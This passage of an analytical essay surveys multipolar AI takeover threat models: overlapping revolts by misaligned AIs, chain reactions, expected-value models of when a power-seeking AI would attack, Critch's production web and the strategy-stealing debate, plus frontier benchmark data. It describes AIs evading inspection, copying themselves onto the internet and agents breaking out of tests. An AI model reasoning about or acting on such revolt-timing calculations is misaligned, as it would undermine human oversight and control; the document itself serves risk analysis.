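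Carlsmith imagines several very powerful AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They are similarly powerful, so they can compete and hold one another in check. But humans, and the institutions that serve them, can no longer compete with any of the AIs. Carlsmith expects humans to lose control of this world, and its future to be shaped around clicks, even though no single AI has taken over.

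Competition stops each AI from dominating the others, as Aschenbrenner said it would, but it doesn't protect humans, because they are no longer competitive. Before we can conclude that having many advanced AIs will keep humans safe, we need a reason to think that humans will stay competitive.

Carlsmith considers whether people could learn to build trustworthy AIs as capable as the misaligned ones, or could rely instead on other advantages, such as control of computer chips, existing armies, simpler software and whatever useful work they can get out of misaligned AIs. He thinks the second approach is mostly a temporary fix, if it works at all, because the best AIs will keep improving.

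### How often revolts would overlap

The click world begins after humans have fallen behind. Until then, humans may be able to deal with one misaligned AI at a time, so the outcome depends heavily on how many revolt at once.

Suppose there are five families of AI, each family revolts on average once in ten years, and people need half a year to regain control after a revolt. If the revolts are independent, the chance that a particular family revolts in a particular half-year is

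1 − e^(−0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 4.9%

When one family revolts, the chance that at least one of the other four does so before people have recovered is

1 − e^(−4 × 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

The chance that all four do is about 0.0006% (0.049^4). On these numbers, people would face two revolts at once about every fourteen years, but almost never five. If three revolts were enough to end human control, the chance of reaching three would be about 1.3% each time a first family revolted.

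These figures depend heavily on the half-year. Carlsmith doubts that people would reverse every seizure of power that falls short of a takeover. An AI might copy itself onto the internet and quietly make money, or persuade a company to act for it, and become one of the many problems the world lives with. People might even keep an AI they know is seeking power. Carlsmith imagines superintelligent chimpanzees that do extremely useful work but want food and entertainment for themselves. They could end up with a lot of power without deceiving anyone, because some people would find them too profitable to give up.

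If people never regain control of an AI that has revolted, the revolts don't need to be close together. With the same failure rate, the chance that all five families have revolted is 10% after ten years and 48% after twenty, even though the revolts are independent.

*On first critical tries in AI alignment* therefore treats short and long periods separately. A world that would collapse even if its AIs revolted at different times over several years is in more danger than one that would collapse only if they revolted within the same few days. But the first kind of world is easier to avoid, because people have more time to notice and correct each revolt.

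### Shocks and chain reactions

Independent AIs are very unlikely to revolt in the same week by chance, but a war or a natural disaster could give them all a reason to. People would have less attention to spare for their AIs, so every misaligned AI's chance of success would rise at the same time. If a war gave each of the five families, independently, a 50% chance of revolting, all five would revolt in about 3% of such wars.

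The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put a shock of this kind at the centre of *What failure looks like* (2019). In his story, AIs that want influence behave well at first, because people give more work to systems that are useful and look harmless. Now and then one of them fails badly. For example, an automated company might disappear with its customers' money. People deal with these failures but keep handing work over to AIs, until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. At that point, the AIs have less reason to stay on good terms with human institutions and more reason to secure influence that would last after a collapse.

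Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery is likely to first become impossible. The shock causes some systems to fail, which makes it worse and causes more to fail. Not all of these systems need to be seeking power. Some may be unable to cope with conditions unlike those in their training, and frightened people make mistakes too. So a few misaligned AIs could end human control if many other systems malfunctioned at the same time.

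One AI's open revolt can also be the shock, and Carlsmith gives several reasons why it might tempt others to revolt. The disorder it causes might improve their own chances. If people caught the first AI, the others might end up in a worse position. And if it succeeded, they might want a share of what it won.

Suppose an AI values a successful revolt at 1, a failed one at 0 and its best non-rogue plan at 0.3. It thinks a revolt has a 10% chance of success, so it behaves. Then another AI revolts, which occupies the security teams that were watching both of them. The first AI's chance rises to 25%, which still isn't enough. But it also expects an inspection to uncover its own earlier break-ins, which lowers the value of behaving to 0.2, so it now prefers to revolt.

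When one AI turns out to be misaligned, the people in charge have good reason to inspect all the others at once. But any AI with something to hide then has a reason to act before the inspection begins.

Small differences between the AIs may determine how far a revolt spreads. Suppose the first of five AIs will revolt alone, the second will revolt once one other has, the third once two have, and so on. One revolt then leads to all five. If the second AI instead waits until two others have revolted, the first revolts alone and the rest don't revolt. Tests of each AI in isolation could easily miss this difference, because four of the five would behave well in both cases.

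Carlsmith notes that such chain reactions make it harder to distinguish separate from coordinated power-seeking, since the later AIs may side with the first. But the AIs don't need to have agreed on anything beforehand, or even to have known about one another.

### Rivals that can't afford to wait

Rivals would make it riskier for a misaligned AI to behave well for years while it prepares to take over, as AIs often do in takeover stories. If an AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, another AI that wants to turn it into pencils is as much of a threat to it as humans are. Its own successor may be a threat too. If a developer's current model wants red paperclips and an update would make it want blue ones, the current model would have to act before the update.

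A simple model shows how this might affect timing. Suppose an AI must first defeat humans and then win a war among all the AIs, in which each has an equal chance. Its overall chance is then its chance of defeating humans divided by the number of AIs. If the first starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of AIs grows by half every year, the AI does best to wait until year 7:

| Year | Chance of defeating humans | Number of AIs (relative to the start) | Overall chance |
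|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 3.4 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 32% | 7.6 | 4.2% |
| 7 | 100% | 17.1 | 5.9% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.6 | 3.9% |

If we swap the growth rates, so that the number of AIs doubles each year and the AI's strength grows by half, its overall chance of success falls from 1% to 0.75% after one year and keeps falling. Its best option is to attack immediately, even though the attack has a 99% chance of failing. The AIs that improve most slowly have the strongest reason to attack early, so people might see many revolts fail before they faced a serious one.

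Rivalry could help humans in other ways. AIs might report one another to gain people's trust, and the rest might turn on any AI that came close to winning. But an AI that wanted more time could provoke a rival into a moderately destructive attack, hoping that frightened governments would stop new AIs from being built.

The model leaves out what the AI gives up by revolting. An AI with even modest prospects under human control would not trade them for a 1% chance of victory. The model also assumes that every AI wants everything. AIs with modest goals could share, and an AI has nothing to fear from a successor that wants the same things. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their tests in July 2026 passed their notes on to newcomers and did not treat them as rivals. But those agents were trying to pass tests, so their behavior is weak evidence about AIs that want to rule.

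We also shouldn't count on failed revolts as a warning. Carlsmith suspects that few AIs would be strong enough to frighten the whole world into a moratorium but too weak to win. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

### The polarity problem

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give rival AIs another option, which is to defend themselves. They begin with two power-seeking AIs, one of which starts later than the other. The leader can disable its rival only if its attack is ready before the rival's defence:

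attack time < rival's lag + defence time

Suppose the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the rival is 15 days behind, and a defence takes 3 days. The rival is safe by day 18, so the leader can't win. If the rival is instead 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days, the leader wins easily. The time each AI takes to become capable of attack doesn't affect the result if it is the same for both.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that if there are two AIs and both know which is ahead, the leader will attack unless failing would leave it much worse off. Attacking is less attractive if there are many AIs and none knows where it ranks, because each would have more opponents to defeat and would be more likely to be attacked while undefended. More rivals therefore make an AI more cautious in this model, whereas in the earlier one they could make it attack sooner. The models differ on whether defence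 works. An AI that can make itself safe has less reason to attack early than one that expects to be overwhelmed whatever it does.

An AI that defends itself does not necessarily protect humans. To compare a world with one dominant AI to a world with many, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single superintelligent AI defeats all the others, humans have about a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many AIs survive, about 10% of them will be on the side of humans. Humans might also have some influence as junior members of an alliance, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many AIs would be safer than one.

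That conclusion depends on whether each AI's 10% chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. If it is, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty AIs is aligned. But if alignment works for every developer or for none, there is a 90% chance that all twenty are misaligned and humans have no advocates.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that humans could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars among AIs. This danger recurs, whereas humans face the risk from a single AI's values only once. If the only danger in a world of many AIs were a 2.3% chance each year of a war that wipes out humanity, humans would have about a 10% chance of surviving a century (0.977^100), no better than with the single AI. For many AIs to be safer than one over two centuries, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 1.2%.

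### AIs as police

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam wants many people and companies to have powerful AI and "to use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". He argues largely from history. His *Two AI futures to choose from* blames some of the last century's worst catastrophes on too much power in too few hands, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is different. *All Watched Over* (2026) likewise credits the success of the United States to its checks and balances, since not all of its presidents have been exceptionally good or clever. It argues that nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence.

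These are good reasons to fear a single dominant AI, or a single owner of all the AIs, but weaker reasons to expect AIs to check one another for the benefit of humans. AIs might check one another without helping humans, just as human institutions check one another without helping chimpanzees. When human institutions compete, every side needs people to fight, work, vote or pay taxes, which gives ordinary people some influence over all of them. Aschenbrenner's examples of powerful agents that others keep in check are China and Amazon, which would both stop working without people, whereas the AIs in Carlsmith's click world might not need people at all.

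Naam says he would change his mind if he believed an AI model "by itself" could pose a serious risk of extinction. That test would miss the danger from AIs acting separately, because none of them could pose that risk alone.

The plan also needs enough trustworthy AIs. Aschenbrenner thought it would be fairly easy to tell one AI to fight another. The US military, for example, has a strong reason to make sure its AI will fight China's. Carlsmith replied that people who use a misaligned AI this way still have to control its opportunities and incentives, which is much the same problem as making it safe. They will also be tempted to give it more resources and freedom to help it win, and even if it fights well, it might keep what it captures.

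Extra watchers also add little if they share a weakness. The same is true of safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven and notes that if they all failed in the same ways, using several would be no safer than using one.

Trustworthy AIs can become irrelevant without being defeated in a conflict if misaligned AIs gain resources faster. Suppose trustworthy AIs start with 10% of all AI resources and increase them by only 5% a year, because their developers spend time and money on safety, while the misaligned AIs increase theirs by 10%. The trustworthy AIs' share falls to about 4% after twenty years and 1% after fifty.

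The balance between attack and defence also matters. Naam argues that wide access to AI lets the people who run websites and other systems find and fix weaknesses themselves. In computer security, this could work if they fix nearly all of them. For example, an attacker and a defender might each search at random for flaws in a program that has 100. If each finds one, the attacker's flaw is almost certainly still open. If each finds 50, about 25 of the attacker's are still open, so the defender is worse off than when each found one. If each finds 99, only about one is still open, and if each finds all 100, none are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that found a similar pattern, with attackers ahead at low levels of investment and defenders possibly ahead at high ones.

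Defenders can also limit the damage from the flaws they miss. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* recommends systems like seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each part of a computer only the access it needs. Mathematical proofs show that seL4 keeps the parts separate, so an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically get the rest. The post favours a world of many AIs, but it still lists a continuous risk of takeover attempts among that world's dangers.

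Other weapons may be harder to defend against than hacking, since a software update cannot protect a city from a new disease. One reader replied to Naam's post by asking people to imagine "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Wide access would give AI to defenders, but also to people who want to make such weapons.

Aschenbrenner suggested using physical force if an AI started to cause havoc. The US Navy could intercept chip shipments, and missiles could destroy the data centres. Carlsmith agreed that controlling computing power could help, but pointed out that running a trained AI takes far less than training one. Misaligned AIs could also buy computing power, steal it or talk people into providing it. Some might be working inside companies or governments that didn't want anyone to interfere, and people might not agree in time that there was a problem.

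The science fiction writer David Brin (2026), in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, sees competition among AIs as the only route to a soft landing. But he says the AIs must compete under "well-defined incentives", or they will evolve as predators, as animals did. Someone has to set and enforce those incentives. Humans can do it only if they have enough power to make the strongest AIs comply. If AIs do it instead, humans depend on the enforcers' motives.

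In a world of many AIs that aren't yet overwhelmingly powerful, Carlsmith expects complicated trading and bargaining between AIs and humans, at least early on, rather than a single bloc of AIs united against humanity. He finds this reassuring. He would also encourage AIs to expose one another. But he considers such measures temporary unless people use the time to learn how to build AIs that are both trustworthy and able to compete.

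## Competing AIs that serve their owners

Humans could lose control even if people learn to build AIs that can compete and reliably do what their owners want. This could happen if the owners are rivals and each gains by leaving more decisions to AI. Andrew Critch's stories about a "production web" are the best-known account of how this might happen.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tells the basic story roughly like this:

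1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and competing companies turn it into software that helps managers run a business.
2. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Some companies replace even the chief executive, and companies that automate less fall behind.
3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Between them they cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, and they eventually need nothing from companies outside the group. This group is the production web.
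4. Software and robots replace the remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages.
5. The companies stop using human-run banks, which are too slow, and regulators can no longer follow the money. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to show in court that the companies are doing any harm.
6. People realise that the companies' aims don't fit with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them.
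7. The companies use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can live.

In Critch's second version, AI replaces the engineers first, and the engineering software later produces the software that replaces managers. In a third, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand regular reports on how each company's spending benefits society. But some countries offer looser rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose importance.

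A fourth version takes about two years. A company releases free software for making automated organisations that arrange business deals and take a cut. Within five months, these organisations have deals with almost every major company. They win people over with free houses and food, and governments are slow to act because the organisations seem to do so much good. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

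In every version, those who hand work to machines outcompete those who don't, so human control keeps shrinking. The result is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, as long as both eventually do. It is also the same whether companies abandon the banks or the banks automate, because people stop handling the money either way.

However, Critch wrote every version to end badly, so the stories illustrate a robust process but don't show that a real one would be robust. We would need evidence that real competitors can't keep people in charge without falling behind their rivals.

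### The walk to the restaurant

Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted and wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler tries to catch up, so the walk is *robust*. The people in front choose the way, but they may change places with those behind, and the group still arrives. This makes the walk *agent-agnostic* too, meaning that it doesn't matter much who does which part. A process with both features is a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP.

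Critch thinks it may be harder to fix or shut down one company's AI than to change the conditions under which all the companies compete. Similarly, to keep one person away from a restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade that person to leave the group. Critch would both give AIs a strong aversion to pushing humans aside and reduce the pressure to produce.

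A process is usually robust because something corrects departures from it. In the production web, competition corrects them, since a company that slows down loses business. Critch doesn't think all robust processes are bad. He supports a proposal to have regulators compete to find good ways of controlling AI, and this competition might protect people just as persistently.

War provides another example. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks, and each promises to answer any attack by annihilating the other. In one version the response is automatic, and in another, people watch the system's reports and have orders to retaliate. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions, so having people in the process doesn't guarantee that they control the result. The people in the second version only carry out a policy that was already dangerous.

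### How people could lose influence

Bostrom had described a more general danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which minds compete freely and can change themselves. They might gradually hand over their thinking to efficient specialised programs until nobody was conscious any more, or give up play, art and friendship because these don't help them compete. He added that intelligent and productive beings could win such a competition without having anything we value. He argued that in some conditions only worldwide control could prevent this outcome, which reverses the usual worry about a single dominant power.

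In 2016, Scott Alexander wrote about an "ascended economy", which Critch describes as a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard human values. Companies in such an economy would not have to please people, because their customers could be other companies. A mine could sell ore to a steelmaker, which sells steel to a robot maker, which sells robots to the mine, so all three could grow without selling anything to a person.

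Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, governments and culture serve people now for two reasons. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI does the work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate influence weakens too because they have less to bargain with.

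The institutions also affect one another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and governments that get their revenue from those companies have less reason to resist. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks but they may still live well, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs.

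*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In the paper's example, set in 2040, fake evidence has ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids. Society could survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it unable to withstand a crisis.

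This adds a way for AI to cause a catastrophe without anyone handing control to it. The collapse might destroy the AIs' data centres along with everything else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) therefore lists accumulative risk separately from a gradual takeover by aligned AI. The two risks depend on different assumptions, so finding one implausible gives little reason to reject the other.

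### A small sector that grows quickly

An invented example shows how competition could reduce people's share of the economy. Suppose human-run companies hold 99% of the world's capital and grow by 5% a year, while fully automated companies hold 1% and grow by 15%. After t years, the automated share is

1.15^t / (1.15^t + 99 × 1.05^t)

It is about 6% after 20 years, 49% after 50 and 99% after 100.

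This disempowerment would be relative, not absolute, so it would be easy to ignore for a long time. The human-run companies would also be more than eleven times their original size after 50 years (1.05^50 ≈ 11.5), so most people might feel that things were going well.

The example assumes that the growth rates never change and that nobody moves money from the slow companies to the fast ones. It also leaves out who owns the automated companies. If the same people own both kinds of company, they have merely moved their wealth into a better investment.

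### Where an aligned company would betray its shareholders

Christiano raised this problem in a reply to Critch. A company whose AI serves its shareholders will also automate, trade quickly and reinvest most of what it earns. But it will do this for the shareholders, and pay them when they want to spend the money. Competition explains why companies produce a lot, but not why people would stop receiving the proceeds. Christiano asked for an example of a specific decision in which an aligned company acts against its owners.

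He also asked why aligned AIs would let people run out of food and oxygen. The companies in the story still build factories and power them. An AI that served people would presumably work just as hard to keep them alive. And if its company was heading for disaster, it could warn the board and help arrange an agreement with the other companies.

Critch's text is partly open to this objection because it describes the companies' true objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters" that developers trained for productive business practices. So the companies in the original story don't simply serve their owners, and Critch accepted that we could call them misaligned.

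He answered with a story about a company whose board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, and rivals that hold fewer win more business, so the board tells the AI to check in less often. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they reach no agreement, and competition law may make one harder to reach.

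In this story, the AI is obeying its owners when it stops consulting them. Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree, and warns against treating very high alignment as perfect. If each decision has a 99.99% chance of being acceptable, the chance that a million decisions are all acceptable is practically zero (0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). But that leads to disaster only if one bad decision is enough to cause it. Otherwise, the company makes about 100 bad decisions, and the outcome depends on whether people can notice and correct them.

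Christiano wasn't persuaded. He saw an AI that keeps a board's members happy from one decision to the next, while drifting away from what they really want, as a central example of misalignment, along with an AI that takes your property and doesn't give it back when you ask. He thought that making individual AIs more faithful to their owners would be the easiest way to prevent the production web.

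Some evidence suggests that a group of faithful AIs may not be faithful as a whole. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives Claude. Groups of these models were better than single models at achieving business goals but scored worse on ethical measures. An automated company will be a group of this kind. However, Großmann admits that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual AIs were perfectly aligned, so small flaws in each might explain the results.

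### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano's optimism is related to an idea he set out two years earlier in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019). The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-term future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something equivalent and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, so that people can decide later what to use it for.

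The name comes from game theory. In some games, such as Hex, an extra move can never hurt you. The second player therefore can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. The AI argument relies on a similar symmetry. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI and able to copy its methods, no group should do worse than the AI on average, so humans should keep about 99% of the influence.

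In the growth example, this means human owners would use AI to run their companies in the same way and also grow by 15% a year, so their share would stay at 99%. For this to work, they need AIs that are as capable as their rivals' and that stay loyal without much supervision.

Owners may also use such AIs badly. The researcher Wei Dai pointed out that deferring to people conflicts with competing against AIs that don't. If an AI goes along with its owner's mistakes, it will do worse than a rival that has no such owner. The best strategy may also be too subtle for the owner to understand, so the owner never approves it. Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind, such as making money while ensuring that the owner stays in control of the company. Such instructions let the AI act quickly, but the owner then has to rely on the AI to judge what "in control" means.

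People may not even try to compete. Those who care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does will spend more and invest less. Christiano thought this might give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage, but Dai replied that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. Christiano was more worried that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. That would be worse than not competing, because it would make the unaligned AI stronger.

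Other strategies can't be copied because humans have more to lose. An AI that needs no air can save money by polluting it, but people can't do the same and survive. Threats can also be one-sided. Suppose humans and a rival AI are equally strong, and a war would give each a 25% chance of winning and a 50% chance of destroying everything. Each side values victory at 10 and destruction at 0. Humans value living under the AI's rule at 4, while the AI values human rule at 0. Fighting is worth 3.5 to humans (0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 4), less than the 4 they get by surrendering, so they would rather surrender. Fighting is worth 2.5 to the AI (0.25 × 10) and surrendering is worth 0, so it would rather fight. The AI can therefore credibly threaten war, but humans can't.

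Strategy-stealing is a useful goal, but it isn't safe to assume it will work. Even when it does, it preserves only influence. If a company always puts off using its wealth for people's benefit because a rival might overtake it, its owners gain nothing, even though it has copied the rival's strategy perfectly.

### What human control costs

Much of the dispute is about how much slower a company grows if people stay in charge. Christiano thinks the difference is tiny. He estimates that an owner who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99% would lose about half of their share of the economy while it grew ten-thousandfold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of such an economy.

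Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run. He was worried about the early years, when companies that ignore human values may gain an advantage too small to alarm regulators but large enough to add up. The growth example shows how much the size of the advantage matters. In each case below, the automated companies start with 1% of capital and grow by 15% a year:

| | Human-run companies grow 5% | Human-run companies grow 12% | Human-run companies grow 14.25% |
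|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share after 20 years | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| After 50 years | 49% | 4% | 1% |
| After 100 years | 99% | 12% | 2% |
| Tax on automated companies' returns that would keep shares constant | 67% | 20% | 5% |

In the last column, human control lowers the growth rate by a twentieth, and the automated companies would take about 700 years to reach half. The tax needed to stop them altogether is much lower than many taxes that companies already pay. In the first column, a government would have to take two-thirds of the returns from its most productive companies, which would give them a strong reason to move abroad.

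Christiano and Critch seem to be considering different kinds of control. It is easy for owners to receive a company's profits and have the right to replace its AI. It is much harder for people to understand and approve what the company does, and this gets harder as AI gets faster. If an AI makes a thousand decisions in the time a person takes to review one, reviewing them all would slow it down a thousandfold. The easier kind of control, which Christiano considers, may be enough if the AIs are reliably loyal, but if they are loyal only while people keep checking, the owners need people to understand and approve what the company does.

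Critch also argued that indifferent companies might win even if control takes few resources, because competitors may find it easier to agree on a simple aim, such as producing more, than on a complicated one, such as preserving human values. The parts of different societies that pursue production would then cooperate with each other better than the societies as a whole would. Christiano questioned how this would work. An American manufacturer that freely shared its best methods with a Chinese one would lose money and be eliminated by competition, so the fact that all manufacturers want high output doesn't give any of them a reason to help a competitor.

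### Who would agree to pay

The outcome also depends on whether rival owners can agree to give up some growth together. Carl Shulman, another critic of the production web, thinks governments could arrange this. The United States, its allies and China account for a large part of the world economy, and they have regulated companies and even invaded countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that continued competition would kill them too. These governments are few enough to negotiate and rich enough to accept slower growth.

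A table of payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* helps to show why the numbers involved matter. Two rivals get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing then pays whatever the other does, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this leaves out dangers that the winner would also face. Suppose racing alone brings a chance d of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A rival that expects the other to hold back should also hold back if

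4 × (1 − d) < 3

which is true when d is more than 25%. Two governments in this position have a good reason to keep an agreement.

A hundred companies do not hold back, even if the total danger is the same. If the total risk is 25% and each company adds a hundredth of it, a company that races alone raises the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. Racing is then worth about 3.99 to it, compared with 3 for holding back. Each company can fully understand the danger and still race. More independent owners therefore make this kind of failure more likely, unless somebody can restrain them all.

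Critch doubted that governments would step in soon enough. He imagined two societies that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about efficient business slowly becomes dominant, and the other society has to copy the group's methods to keep up. The change is never sudden enough to bring the leaders together. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that, before the end of the century, two or more societies would give up control in this way and humans would die out as a result. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. Shulman noted that his own argument would also weaken if AI let small companies and countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

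### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of the ways societies respond to threats. He says the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to respond to AI as they do to other threats, by forming movements, changing their minds and fighting.

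They may even react before AI has done much harm. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks fear of powerful AI could similarly cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a *social singularity*. This could lead to strict limits on AI or to serious conflict.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account governments respond with more of it, so resistance makes the problem worse. She also allows for partial recoveries. In Critch's third story, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but by then a government could do so only through a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

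Whether resistance can work therefore depends on when it starts. In the growth example, automated companies hold only 6% of capital after 20 years, and a determined government could still close them. Rising wealth might make people complacent in those years, but job losses would make them less so. Jedlička's objection is strongest here, because voters don't need to understand a slow shift in the ownership of capital to notice that they are out of work. If a movement succeeded in one country, that country would still face competition from countries without one.

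### People who own nothing

Christiano's objection applies to shareholders, but most people live mainly on wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Every company's AI works as intended and production triples to 300, but the workers' share falls to 10%. Workers now receive 30, half as much as before, while owners receive 270.

A tax of only about 11% on the owners' income would restore the lost wages (30/270). But Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may lose their bargaining power at the same time as their income. People would then depend on the owners' goodwill, or on laws made while workers still had some influence.

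If a small group of owners keeps control of the AIs, humanity as a whole has not been disempowered. But humans could become more likely to lose all control, because far fewer people would need to make a mistake or be willing to hand their companies over completely to the AIs.

In some versions, there are no human owners. Companies can own one another's shares, and it isn't clear that anyone owns the automated organisations in Critch's fourth story. Christiano's question about betrayed shareholders doesn't apply to an organisation without shareholders. Governments could prevent this by requiring every company to have human owners who can replace its AI, but this would make little difference if the owners never used that right.

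### Whether this is still misalignment

Großmann argues that we should judge whether an AI is misaligned by aims fixed in advance, not by how things turn out. If we called every AI that contributes to a disaster misaligned, aligned AIs could never cause one, by definition. If an AI had invented the design behind today's language models in 2000, as its developers wished, it wouldn't become misaligned just because somebody later used the invention to do harm.

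Judged this way, Critch's original production web is partly an argument about misalignment. The companies' AIs have aims that nobody intended and prevent their owners from stopping them. Competition explains why people deployed such AIs and gave them so much freedom. Better alignment would prevent this version, as Christiano said, and so would an agreement to deploy AI more slowly.

In a different version of the story about the board, the AI would stop as soon as the board told it to. Each board could take back control of its own company, but none does because it would lose to the others. This version is not an argument about misalignment, because the AI does what its owners ask.

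This argument does need a reason why the loss of control would be permanent. As long as every AI obeys an order to stop, people can regain control by giving the order together, even after decades of failing to agree. In Critch's original story, they can't do this because the factories are well defended and ignore their owners, so that story still depends on misalignment. In his third story, so many people depend on the automated companies for food, income and medicine that they would fight anyone who tried to close them. Even if the AIs were perfectly obedient, people would have to persuade or defeat one another before they could take back control.

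## One AI or many: the frontier from 2023 to 2026

The single-AI argument starts from one AI far ahead of the rest, while the arguments about coalitions, separate revolts and competing owners start from several AIs of roughly equal strength. The record since 2023 provides some evidence of which of these situations we are in.

If one AI is becoming dominant, its lead should widen and rivals should take longer and longer to match it. If the field consists of separate services, as Drexler describes, the best systems for law, chip design and mathematics should be different systems, each built for its job, and general agents should be rare. A third possibility is that a few companies train general models of similar strength and run a huge number of copies of each. In that case, the lead should change often, the same few models should be near the top in most kinds of work, and rivals should reach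 the same results at about the same time.

### From GPT-4's long lead to a tie

In 2023 one model was clearly ahead. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

The lead began to move between companies in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the leader among models that answer without first writing out their reasoning changed five times in less than ten months: OpenAI led in May 2024, Anthropic in June, Google in September, Anthropic again in October, Google in December and OpenAI in February 2025.

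A model can also lose its lead to its own developer's next model, so short leads for models don't rule out a long one for a company. Once reasoning models are included, OpenAI was ahead for much of 2025 and early 2026. But its margin stayed small, as these index scores show:

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5: 150.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 146.2 | Claude Opus 4.1: 144.3 |
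| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro: 154.7 | Gemini 3 Pro: 153.4 | Claude Opus 4.5: 149.6 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 155.1 | Claude Fable 5: 161.0 |

Google led for about three weeks in late 2025, between the releases of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on February 5, 2026, and their scores were 0.3 points apart.

When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it had passed GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, which put Anthropic first for the first time in over a year. Epoch AI's table now has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Both scores have a margin of error of several points, so we can't tell from them which company is ahead.

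The lead kept changing in the autumn. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch AI later put Astra at 169. On November 11, Epoch AI's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and within a week GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

Google, the third company in the table, was about six points behind the leader in June 2026, a wider gap than in either earlier row. So the frontier could be narrowing to two companies, even though no single company is pulling ahead of all the others.

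### How far behind the open-weight models are

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it, so the gap between these models and the best closed ones matters to people who want powerful AI to be widely available. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this gap by how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score.

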